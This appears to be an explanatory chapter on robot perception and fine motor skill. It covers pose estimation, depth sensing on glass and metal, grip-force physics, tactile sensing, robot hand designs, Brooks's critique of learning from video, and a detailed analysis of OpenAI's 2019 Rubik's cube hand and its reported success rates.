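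The robot also needs the object's pose, meaning its position and orientation, which take six numbers to describe for a rigid object. In the BOP Challenge, the main public contest for estimating pose, the best score on objects used in training rose from 56.9 out of 100 in 2017 to 85.6 in 2023, according to *BOP Challenge 2023 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (2024). A year later, software was almost as accurate with unfamiliar objects, although it was still noticeably worse at finding them in the image (*BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation*, 2025). But in the 2023 contest the software was given a 3D model of each unfamiliar object and up to five minutes to process it, and few homes could supply a model of every object.

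A camera records only the nearest surface along each line of sight, so the back of the mug is missing from the depth map. Fitting a stored model to the visible part also supplies the missing part. Without a stored model, the robot can look from another angle, or a network trained on many complete shapes can estimate what is hidden. The estimate will often be good for a bottle, which is symmetrical, but not for a mug whose handle is at the back.

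Finally, the robot has to judge which actions an object allows, which researchers call the object's affordances. A two-fingered gripper needs two opposite surfaces close enough together to fit between its fingers, and finding them is largely a geometric problem. *MG-Grasp* (2026) reconstructs objects from a few ordinary images and looks for such surfaces. Its robot succeeded in 35 of 40 grasps and cleared all 35 objects.

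Geometry is less informative about whether a surface will hold an object or how a drawer will open. A flat, level surface looks like a good place for a pan, but it may be the lid of a cardboard box. A handle suggests that a drawer opens and in which direction, but not whether it is locked or how hard to pull. *VGGT-∀* uses the scene tokens of VGGT-Ω to add information about what a place is for, but its robot would still have to try the drawer to find out whether it sticks.

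### Glass, metal, cloth and hidden objects

Because light passes through glass, a depth camera may measure the table behind a tumbler or return no measurement. In the tests reported in *MIR-Depth* (2026), software using depth maps from older methods planned grasps that would have driven the gripper into the tabletop. Polished metal is also difficult because its reflections shift as the camera moves, so points that match in two images may be different points on the object.

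Han and colleagues showed how much the material matters by having a robot hang up plastic, steel and glass cups. Their policies received colour images alone (RGB), colour images with a depth map (RGB-D), a point cloud (a set of 3D coordinates for visible surfaces), or pairs of images from two cameras.

| Input | Plastic cup | Steel cup | Glass cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
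| RGB-D | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Point cloud, better of two versions | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Image pairs | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Specialised methods do much better. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, trained a network to fill the holes that depth cameras leave. During training they hid 60% to 90% of the depth map, prioritising the parts the camera had missed, and the network inferred the hidden depth from the colour image. With the repaired depth, a robot hand grasped clear glassware and highly reflective bowls. *TransGraspNet* (2026), which is designed for transparent laboratory equipment, reports 48 successes in 50 simple grasps and 43 in 50 hard ones. *MG-Grasp*, which isn't designed for glass, succeeded in 11 of 20. Glass is therefore difficult for robots but not a permanent barrier, at least for picking things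 up.

Cloth is a more basic problem because it has no fixed shape, so six numbers for position and orientation cannot describe it. A crumpled towel also hides most of its surface. To fold it, a robot needs to find a corner and tell whether it is holding one layer or two, which is often impossible to see. The BOP contests use only rigid objects, so they do not test this.

In clutter, objects hide each other and their outlines merge. One of the methods compared in *MIR-Depth* merged neighbouring glass objects, which could cause a gripper to try to pick up two tumblers as one.

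The robot's own hand is the most awkward obstacle, because the fingers block the view just when the robot needs the most precision. A camera in the wrist or palm helps until the object covers it. After that, better depth perception cannot help because no camera can see the surface, and the robot has to rely on touch or on its last good estimate of where the object was.

### Whether robots need an explicit 3D model

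A robot could build a 3D model of the scene and use the coordinates to plan its movements. Or its policy could convert images directly into movements, with any information about distance spread through the network in a form nobody can read. Researchers disagree about which works better.

In early comparisons, policies performed best when given explicit 3D coordinates. *Point Cloud Matters* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested different inputs on 19 simulated tasks. With one type of policy, the average success rate was 39% for the best point-cloud version, 34% for the best RGB-D version and 32% for the best RGB version. Point clouds also did best with the other type of policy. Depth maps often made performance worse, although they contain much the same information as point clouds.

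Part of the reason may be that moving the camera changes the values in a depth map even if nothing in the scene has moved. Coordinates measured from the robot stay the same. In *See like a Robot*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated each pixel's position relative to the gripper and added it to the image features in π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model. Average success on four real tasks rose from 37.5% to 70%, and success on the most precise task, putting a peg in a hole, rose from 4 to 13 of 20 attempts. The demonstrations came from eight camera positions, which favours a method that makes camera position irrelevant. In simulated kitchens the gain was smaller, from 55.1% to 61.5%.

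*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote programs to control a robot. Agents with depth information scored 17.3 percentage points higher on average than agents without it. One agent without depth information built a rough camera model by moving the robot by known amounts and watching how the image changed. It evidently needed some explicit geometry, though the model worked only where the scene matched its assumptions.

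Han and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On five real tabletop tasks, policies that received image pairs succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 43% for RGB, 41% for RGB-D and at most 27% for point clouds. Sensor noise explains some of this gap, but point clouds also did badly on most of the simulated tasks, where depth was perfect. They also found that point-cloud policies could fail completely unless the points were carefully cropped and sampled. Point-cloud networks also have far less training data than image networks, as *ExStereo* (2026) points out.

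The success of Han and colleagues' policies shows that a policy can extract what it needs from an image pair without a calculated depth map. The pair still contains depth information, so this result doesn't mean that robots can ignore distance. A policy may not need a point cloud to cope with moved cameras either. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026), a policy based on image features handled new camera positions about as consistently as a point-cloud policy and performed better overall.

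Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much information about depth a robot policy contains. They trained a small network to predict depth from the internal states of GR00T-N1.5, an Nvidia model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The predictions were right for 63% of pixels by the δ<sub>1</sub> standard, compared with 89% using the internal states of VGGT, a geometric foundation model. Yet GR00T succeeded in 72% of attempts at simulated kitchen tasks, and simply adding VGGT's information made no significant difference.

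The extra geometry did help after further training on all eight tasks together. It also raised the success rate from 17.2% to 21.5% when the robot had only one camera. With several cameras, a policy can probably learn some of the same information on its own.

In Yang and colleagues' trials with a real humanoid, better depth perception helped the robot reach an object more than it helped it finish the task. With VGGT's information, the robot reached the object in 84% of attempts, up from 58%. Its success rate for the whole task, which included grasping, lifting and putting the object down, rose from 22% to 28%, a difference that could be due to chance.

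The evidence therefore doesn't support making an explicit 3D model a requirement for physical skill. Such a model is most useful when the task requires precision, or when the cameras are few or moving. A robot can often make up for a rough sense of distance by watching its hand approach and correcting the movement, as people who have lost sight in one eye learn to do. This also affects how to read definitions of AGI that include depth perception, such as the one from Burnell and colleagues. A system that can pour water into glasses at different distances has the ability that matters for physical work, even if it cannot state any of those distances in metres.

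## What fine motor skill consists of

When a robot closes its fingers around a glass, the fingers hide the spots where they touch it, and what happens at those spots determines whether the glass stays in the hand. Dexterity, or fine motor skill, is precise and adaptable control of objects with the fingers or a gripper. Lighting a match requires all of its main parts:

- choosing contacts, by taking the match near the end without the head
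- regulating force, so that the stick neither slides nor snaps
- sensing slip, by noticing that the stick has begun to move against the skin
- moving the match within the hand until the head points at the box
- recovering from error, such as a dropped match or a failed strike

Strength, speed and repeatable precision are different from fine motor skill, and factory robots have had them for decades. Some robot hands have them too. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes one whose fingertips can push with 34.4 newtons, enough to hold up 3.5 kg, and return to the same position to within 0.03 mm. Another moved its fingers at about 3,500 degrees per second. These figures are little help in predicting whether either hand could light a match. Returning to exactly the same position helps only if the match is always in the same place.

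Dexterity doesn't require five fingers. Chopsticks work as a kind of two-fingered gripper, and a person can use them to pick up a single grain of rice. Shaw (2026) writes in *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands* that most robots still have two-fingered grippers and work in controlled settings, because more capable hands are expensive and hard to deploy.

### Grip force and delay

A finger that presses on the side of an object with force F can resist a downward pull of up to μF, where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the two surfaces grip each other. Two fingers on opposite sides can therefore hold up an object of mass m if 2μF is at least its weight, mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). The smallest force that works is:

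F = mg/(2μ)

For a 100 g object and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 1 N to keep the object from slipping. Lifting it quickly takes more force, about 1.5 N per finger if it accelerates upwards at 5 m/s².

Now suppose the object is fragile and breaks at 3 N. The robot can safely use any force between 1 and 3 N. If the surface is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, the minimum rises to 2.5 N. At 0.15 the minimum is 3.3 N, so any pinch firm enough to hold the object would break it, and the robot has to support it from below instead. A robot usually knows neither the coefficient nor the mass in advance and can't estimate either well from a photograph, so it has to start with a rough estimate and correct it.

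The correction has to come quickly. An object that the fingers release completely falls a distance h = gt²/2 in t seconds, or about 5 cm in 100 milliseconds. The fingers then have to stop a moving object, which takes more force than holding a still one. To stop it within a further distance s, each finger needs:

F = (mg/(2μ)) × (1 + h/s)

The table applies this to the same 100 g object, with a coefficient of 0.5 and a stopping distance of 1 cm.

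| Delay before the fingers respond | Distance fallen | Force needed from each finger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.5 mm | 1.0 N |
| 20 ms | 2 mm | 1.2 N |
| 50 ms | 1.2 cm | 2.2 N |
| 100 ms | 4.9 cm | 5.8 N |
| 200 ms | 19.6 cm | 20 N |

A robot that responds after 50 ms can stop the fragile object from slipping without crushing it, but one that responds after 100 ms must either drop it or crush it. The calculation underestimates the slower robot's difficulty, because it assumes that the object is long enough to stay between the fingers and that friction doesn't weaken once sliding begins, as it usually does.

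A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can miss the first 33 ms of a fall, and the software then needs time to interpret the picture and choose a movement. Some robots therefore have a separate, faster controller beneath the main policy to handle contact, as Pei describes. The policy might decide where to carry a glass while the lower controller tightens the grip. The best time to tighten is when the glass has barely started to slide, long before a camera would show it falling.

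### Touch in the human hand

Each finger has three joints, usually counted as four degrees of freedom because the knuckle also moves sideways. These movements aren't fully independent. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* points out that most people cannot bend the last joint of a finger without bending the one before it. More than 30 muscles move the hand. Many of the strongest are in the forearm and pull on the fingers through tendons, which keeps the fingers slim.

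The hairless skin of one hand also contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light mechanical contact, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), takes these figures from a review of research by Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades at Umeå University. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation and help people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other nerve endings detect stretching of the skin, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register length and tension.

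People also use prediction to make up for the delay in their reactions. Johansson found that before lifting an object, people judge from its appearance what it is made of, estimate its weight, and choose how much force to use. Sometimes they are wrong, as when someone lifts an empty carton that looked full, but they adapt quickly.

Two videos from Johansson's laboratory show what happens when the fingertips lose their sense of touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match, her muscles work normally, and she has feeling in the rest of her hand. Yet she repeatedly fails to take a match from the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches and gets hold of one, but fumbles turning it the right way round.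 She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long.

Brooks uses the videos to argue that robots will need a far better sense of touch. The videos are good evidence that touch matters, but they show only one person, who had a lifetime of practice with feeling in her fingertips and hardly any without it. Someone who worked with numb fingers for a year would probably get much better at it. She also did light the match, so even this delicate task didn't strictly require fingertip sensation.

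The anaesthetic made her clumsy but no less intelligent, which is another reason not to treat a robot's failure at the coffee test as a lack of intelligence.

### What robot hands give up

Some robot hands can match a human hand on a single measure. The maker of the Sharpa Wave, a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, says it has over 1,000 touch sensors per fingertip and can detect a force of 0.005 N, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*. That force is about the weight of half a gram, and a human fingertip has about as many receptors as the robot's has sensors. It is harder to combine such sensing with enough strength and durability at a price people will pay.

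Part of the difficulty is where to put the motors. A motor in each joint makes a hand easy to control and simulate, because turning the motor by a known amount turns the joint by a known amount. But small motors heat up and provide limited force. Motors in the forearm can be larger and pull on the fingers through tendons, much as human muscles do. Tendons stretch, rub and go slack, however, so the controller's estimate of where the fingers are can be less accurate.

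The LEAP hands, research hands that Kenneth Shaw helped develop at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrate several of these choices. The first, described in *LEAP Hand* (2023), has motors in its joints and takes four hours to assemble. It cost an eighth as much as the Allegro Hand, its closest competitor. *Bimanual Dexterity for Complex Tasks* (2024) describes a smaller, more flexible hand that Shaw and colleagues developed next, with a movable palm and soft-skinned fingers that bend on impact instead of breaking. In *Demonstrating LEAP Hand v2*, Shaw and Pathak present a much cheaper version with half as many degrees of freedom as the original.

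*CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand with soft joints between rigid finger segments and 15 motors that pull on tendons. The researchers found that the CRAFT hand improved the handling of fragile and slippery items when a person operated it remotely. It also survived impacts that would break the first LEAP Hand.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Cost | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
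| LEAP Hand | 16 | $2,000 | Rigid, with motors in the joints |
| LEAP Hand V2, advanced version | 21 | $5,000, according to *CRAFT* | Soft skin over a rigid skeleton, with a movable palm |
| LEAP Hand v2, basic version | 8 | $200 | Mixed rigid and soft parts |
| CRAFT | 15 motors | Under $600 | Soft joints, rigid segments and tendons |

Price is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Many earlier research projects used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which costs more than $100,000, but by 2026 a hand with 22 degrees of freedom was available for about $6,500, according to Pei. Several cheap hands, including CRAFT, can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, so the range of shapes a hand can form is no longer much of an obstacle either.

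Durability is still a problem. A hand that grasps something every ten seconds makes 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift. ORCA, an open-source hand with tendons, completed 10,000 cycles without failure, which is less than four shifts. The maker of the Wuji Hand claims over 300,000 grasps, or about 104 shifts. According to Koetsier's *Neo’s amazing new hands*, 1X reports more than two million cycles under load for the wrist joints of its NEO robot, but a wrist is sturdier than a finger. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

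On 1 October 2026, Boston Dynamics unveiled a new hand for its humanoid robot Atlas, designed with that kind of use in mind. "Hands are a ruthless design trade-off," said Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behaviour, in an interview quoted in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026). The new hand has 13 degrees of freedom, up from seven, with four in the thumb and three in each of three fingers. It has pressure sensors across the fingertips and palm and can carry over 45 kg, according to *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (Europa Press, 2026).

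The company left out the little finger after employees fastened theirs to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that they decided a fifth digit wasn't worth three more motors. The motors sit in the joints as replaceable modules, so a worn joint doesn't require replacing the whole hand.

In the company's video, Atlas fits a bit into an electric drill, drills a hole in a piece of wood, turns a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, and moves two golf balls around in its hand (김 (2026), in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화*). These tasks involve most parts of dexterity, including in-hand manipulation, which the previous hand was not designed for. But a video of successes doesn't show how often the robot fails.

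Xiaomi, which makes a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, disagreed with Boston Dynamics about how many are worth having. It studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15–38% higher rates of stable grasping than those with 6 to 15. Both companies had an interest in the designs they were judging. Both may be right, because Xiaomi measured how well a hand grasps, while Boston Dynamics also considered how often it would need repair.

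### Brooks's argument that video is not enough

Better hands are of little use without the skill to control them, and many companies hope to teach that skill with video of people at work. Brooks argued in September 2025 that this will fail. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because it started from data that preserved what mattered. People had already developed ways to record and transmit all three.
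2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, and video leaves it out.
4. So robots that learn mainly from video will not become dexterous.

Brooks adds that engineers built knowledge of human senses into the early stages of successful systems, for example by designing image networks to recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. This point is weaker now, since many newer vision networks build in less of that structure and learn more of it from data, but the main argument does not depend on it. A photograph of a cat contains everything a person needs to label it, whereas a video of someone holding a glass looks the same whether they are pressing with 2 N or 4 N, so no amount of processing could recover the difference.

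Video contains some indirect evidence about force. A sponge flattens under the fingers, and a glass that doesn't fall must be held with at least the minimum force needed. A robot can learn more from this evidence about soft objects than hard ones, and more about whether a grip worked than how close it came to failing.

Brooks also doubts that the right thing to learn is a policy that maps each moment's sensations directly to an action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The woman with numb fingertips, for instance, stopped trying to grab a match and tidied the box first. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. He acknowledges that his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't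 make it wrong.

Figure's robots learned to fold towels largely from data on human behaviour, but this doesn't test the claim, because folding towels takes little finger skill. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, observed that a robot can fold a towel by opening and closing its hands with a precision of 1 to 3 cm, and can check its grip by eye. Holson proposed harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. The new Atlas hand isn't a counterexample either, because it has touch sensors and Boston Dynamics is training it by reinforcement learning in simulation.

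The better counterexamples are robots that did delicate tasks without touch sensing or with very little touch in their training data. The robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019 used no readings from touch sensors. Dyna Robotics' DYNA-2, pretrained on human video, could turn the key of a lockbox. It may have learned what to do from the video and how hard to turn from further training on robot data. That combination would avoid much of Brooks's objection, because a robot can learn the forces missing from the video through its own practice.

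A robot can also detect contact without touch sensors. When a finger meets resistance, its motor draws more current and its joint stops short of the intended position. Software can estimate force from these signals, and a hand called DexHand 021 does this with an error below 0.2 N, according to Pei. That is accurate enough for the 100 g object, which needs 1 N and breaks at 3 N. Another design uses springy tendons to estimate when a finger makes contact and how stiff the object is, without vision or touch sensors. Unlike skin, however, these methods give only a rough idea of where on the fingertip the contact is, and friction inside the finger can mask the faint vibrations of a slip.

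Soft materials also reduce the need for sensing. A flexible finger gives way when it presses too hard and spreads the force over a larger area, so the controller can be less precise. This is probably why CRAFT did well with fragile items.

Recent evidence favours Brooks on the quality of data. In a comparison that Pei cites, a model called Liber-0 learned more from 10,000 hours of data from people wearing gloves than from two million hours of web video, with identical later training. But gloves also record finger positions far more accurately than web video does, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from touch.

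To isolate the effect of touch, researchers would have to train the same policy twice on the same hand, once with touch readings and once without. They would need to measure damage and excess force as well as success rates, since a robot could put every egg in the box but crack half of them. Even a large benefit might be hard to carry over to other robots, because touch sensors vary widely and Pei found little evidence that what a policy learns with one kind transfers to another. Cameras are much more alike, so video remains attractive to companies even if Brooks is right about what it leaves out.

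## Solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand

A robot that solves a Rubik's cube has to find a sequence of turns that restores the colours, keep track of the cube's state, and turn the faces without dropping the cube. Only the turning takes dexterity, and how much it takes depends on the robot's design. In 2019, OpenAI chose an especially hard version, in which one humanlike hand had to both hold the cube and turn its faces.

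### Finding the moves

A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, but computers could work out solutions decades before robots could handle a cube. Thistlethwaite published a 52-move method in 1981, and by 1997 Korf had a program that found the shortest solutions (Li, Xi and colleagues, *Learning to Solve a Rubik's Cube with a Dexterous Hand*, 2019). Programs like Korf's try every sequence of one turn, then of two, and so on, and abandon any sequence that can't reach the solution within the current limit. Herbert Kociemba's solver, which OpenAI's team used, finds a short solution almost instantly. No cube needs more than 20 turns if a half-turn counts as one turn, or 26 if it counts as two.

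Purpose-built machines turn the faces quickly without any dexterity. They typically have a motor for each face, so they never need to change their grip. *Un robot resuelve el cubo Rubik en 0,081 segundos* (Qué!, 2026) reports that Mitsubishi Electric regained the world record in December 2026 with a machine that solves a cube in 0.081 seconds, and that the strength of the cube now limits the speed.

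### OpenAI's hand, cameras and cube

OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial hand with 20 powered joints. The hand had been around for 15 years, so the novelty was in the software. Kociemba's solver supplied the moves, which the team broke into rotations and flips (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). A rotation turns the top face by 90 degrees, and a flip rolls the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The hand turned only the top face because that was much easier than turning any other.

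The hand sat in a cage with three cameras. A neural network estimated the cube's position and orientation from their images, while a motion-capture system tracked lights in the fingertips. How far each face had turned was harder to measure from the images because the palm and fingers hid much of the cube, so for most experiments the team used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth. They replaced the internal parts of a commercial "smart" cube, which could register only complete quarter-turns, because they needed a precision of about 5 degrees.

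They also tested a version that used only the cameras. Its cube was ordinary except for a corner cut out of each centre sticker, which let the network detect which way a face had turned. In both versions, the system started from a known arrangement and tracked the changes, so it never had to read the colours of a scrambled cube.

### Training in simulation

The team trained the hand's policy entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning. The policy received a reward for getting closer to the next rotation or flip, a bonus of 5 for completing it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The simulated cube had 26 separate pieces with 66 degrees of freedom in total. Perfectly sharp edges made the pieces jam, so the team rounded the edges, as toymakers do.

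The policy got about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, using 64 graphics processors and more than 29,000 ordinary processor cores. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), says that children need several years to master solving the cube one-handed.

Simulated practice is useful only if the skill transfers to a real hand. As Irpan (2019) points out, OpenAI took two months, from May to July 2017, to solve the cube with a simulated hand. A year later, its real hand could manipulate only a plain block, and it did not solve a real cube until October 2019. No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong.

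Domain randomization addresses this by varying the simulation. If a policy has to work with many different cube sizes, levels of friction and motor delays, the real world may be one more variation. When trained without such variation, the neural network that processed the camera images misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulated images but 129 degrees in real ones. With variation, the error in real images was about 8 degrees.

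### Automatic domain randomization

Engineers used to choose the range of each condition by hand. If the range is too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot. If it is too wide from the start, the policy may never learn at all. OpenAI's method, automatic domain randomization (ADR), widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Each condition, such as the size of the cube, starts at a single value. For the policy, these values came from measurements of the real hand.
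2. In about half of the practice runs, the algorithm draws every condition at random from its current range.
3. In the others, it sets one randomly chosen condition to the upper or lower limit of its range and draws the rest at random. It records how many rotations and flips the policy completes, up to a maximum of 50.
4. After 240 such results for one limit, it takes their average. If the average is 20 or more, the limit moves outwards by a small fixed step. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inwards. Otherwise it stays where it is.
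5. The algorithm clears those results and continues, while training goes on with the new ranges.

The policy therefore gets a harder range of cubes only after it can handle those at the edge of its current range. By the end of training, the simulated cubes were between 4.9 and 6.6 cm wide and weighed between 36 and 158 g, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength.

The policy received no direct information about the conditions in each trial, but it had a memory and could infer some of them. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. The team also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial but soon more than 80% accurate. The policy adapted without any change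 to its trained weights, much as people adjust their grip on an unfamiliar tool.

The fairest test of ADR used a simpler task, turning a block to a requested orientation. After equally long training on the same computers, a policy trained with manually chosen randomization ranges averaged 2.7 orientations in a row on the real hand, while one trained with ADR averaged 13.3. Longer training on more computers raised the ADR average to 32.

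### How often the hand succeeded

For the main test, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. Each policy had ten trials, all using the same randomly generated scramble, which required 43 steps (26 rotations and 17 flips). A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent more than 128 seconds on one step, or completed 50 steps.

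The last column is calculated from the individual trials. It divides the number of completed steps by the number of completed and failed steps.

| Training | How the system measured the faces | Average steps completed | Reached 22 steps | Reached 43 steps | Success per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% | 79% |
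| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% | 94.7% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% | 97.1% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% | 92.8% |

OpenAI reported that its best policy succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo and 20% of the time on a "maximally difficult" scramble that takes 26. Irpan and others described these as the rates for average scrambles and for the hardest possible ones. Both descriptions are misleading. There are 12 possible quarter-turns, so 15 or fewer of them can produce at most about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> arrangements, less than one in 2,500 of the total. The 60% rate therefore applies to cubes much easier than average.

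The team tested an ordinary random scramble, not one of the hardest arrangements, though it happened to take 26 quarter-turns, the number that those few arrangements need. The 20% rate is therefore the better estimate of how often the hand could solve a properly scrambled cube. With two successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

To test how the hand handled disturbances while it worked, the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not been trained with any of these, but the hand still completed several rotations and flips under each. The team published videos of these demonstrations but no success rates, so they show that the disturbances didn't always stop the hand, but not how much worse it performed. The researchers measured the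 effects of similar disturbances in simulation, where disabling a random joint raised the failure rate sharply. The rate then fell as the policy adapted, but stayed above its original level.

### How errors compound over a solve

If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is:

P = p<sup>n</sup>

The success per step is therefore p = P<sup>1/n</sup>. For the 22-step threshold, 0.6<sup>1/22</sup> gives 97.7%. For all 43 steps, 0.2<sup>1/43</sup> gives 96.3%.

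The two answers differ mostly because there were only ten trials. Two ended after exactly 22 steps, and one after 42. If the first two had each failed one step sooner, the 60% would have been 40%, and if the other had lasted one step longer, the 20% would have been 30%. The 97.1% in the table is more reliable because it uses every trial, with 268 completed steps and eight failures.

A success rate of 97.1% sounds high for a single step, but it is far too low for a long task.

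| Success per step | Steps per failure | Chance of completing 22 steps | Chance of completing 43 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | 35 | 52% | 28% |
| 99% | 100 | 80% | 65% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 99.977% | 4,300 | 99.5% | 99% |

To complete the full sequence 99% of the time, the hand could fail only about once in 4,300 steps, roughly 120 times less often than it did. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate was at least 99% would take about 300 full solves in a row without a failure, or 35 hours at the hand's pace of about seven minutes per solve.

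The steps weren't really independent. The team noticed that the hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before the policy had adapted, and after it had been stuck on a rotation for a while. Rotations also took nearly twice as long as flips. The formula is still a useful guide to how reliable each step must be when any failure ends the task, but it underestimates the chance of success when a robot can notice a failure and try again.

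### The dispute over the word "solve"

Gary Marcus called OpenAI's announcement misleading within days. He mainly objected that the hand relied on an existing algorithm for the solution and hadn't learned to solve the puzzle, according to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*. He considered the work itself impressive and suggested that "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" would have been a better title.

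OpenAI had disclosed in the announcement that it used Kociemba's algorithm. The team explained in a footnote that it had left the moves to the algorithm to focus on perception and dexterous manipulation, which were still difficult for machines. Exxact, a computer supplier whose blog defended the project, complained that Marcus had made the same point three times in a list of seven. The Next Web agreed in *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* that OpenAI's language was misleading, but thought that manipulating the cube was a greater achievement than solving it, since a cube solver is easier to build than a hand that doesn't drop things.

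OpenAI was right to leave the planning to a solver, because learning to plan would have added nothing to a study of dexterity. But its announcement opened by saying that it had trained neural networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube", which a reader could easily take to include working out the moves.

The sensors are a better reason for complaint. OpenAI's announcement gives the 60% and 20% rates without mentioning that they came from the cube with built-in sensors. It lists a regular cube, tracked only by cameras, as the last prototype, but omits that this version never completed the full scramble in ten trials. Those results are in the technical paper, which few readers of the announcement probably opened.

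### Robots that notice their mistakes

A few months before OpenAI's announcement, Li and colleagues, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had a simulated Shadow hand solve 90.3% of 1,400 scrambled cubes. They did not transfer the policy to a real hand, and they used the smaller 2×2×2 cube. It has about 3.7 million arrangements and can always be solved in 14 quarter-turns or fewer. They tested 100 cubes at each distance from the solution, from one move to 14. Most random scrambles take 10 to 12 moves to solve, and at those distances the hand solved 80% to 89% of the cubes.

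The more useful result comes from comparing two versions of the system. One performed its planned moves without checking them. The other checked the cube after each action, and if something had gone wrong, it moved the cube to a random position and tried again or planned a new solution. Without checking, the success rate fell from 93% for cubes one move from the solution to 46% for those 14 moves away. With checking, it fell only from 100% to 88%.

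Their results also show that the formula can be far off. Tested separately, the two basic actions succeeded 95.2% and 92.3% of the time. The hardest cubes took about 33 actions, and even at the higher rate, 33 independent actions would all succeed only 20% of the time. The version without checking succeeded 46% of the time. One possible reason is that the separate tests began from random positions, whereas in a solve each action began where the last one had left the cube.

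Errors can also build up without any single step failing. *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube* (Yang, Lancaster and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard test in which a robot picks up an ordinary cube and performs a set number of rotations, in one trial or five consecutive trials. Twenty rotations are enough to solve any cube. The team tried the test at the University of Washington with PR2, a two-armed robot that has simple grippers and used no learned policy.

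Each small piece of the cube is 1.9 cm wide, so a gripper that is off by more than half that width, 9.5 mm, can hold the wrong layers. If every change of grip added 2 mm of error in the same direction, the total would exceed that limit at the fifth change. When PR2, a robot with two simple grippers, looked at the cube only once, at the start, it could reliably perform just five rotations. With fingertip sensors measuring the cube's position before each grasp, it completed 20 rotations in all five trials, and 100 rotations in a single trial that took 37 minutes. The protocol doesn't require teams to report failed attempts, so the 100-rotation trial may be a best case. Still, PR2's grippers appear to have been more reliable at turning a cube than OpenAI's five-fingered hand.

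By September 2026, a real five-fingered hand could do much better, though on the smaller cube. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a hand with 22 joints on a robot arm at the University of California San Diego. The thumb and middle finger hold the cube while a learned policy moves the other three fingers. A conventional planner decides which layer to turn, and the arm can put the cube on a table and pick it up again with a different grip.

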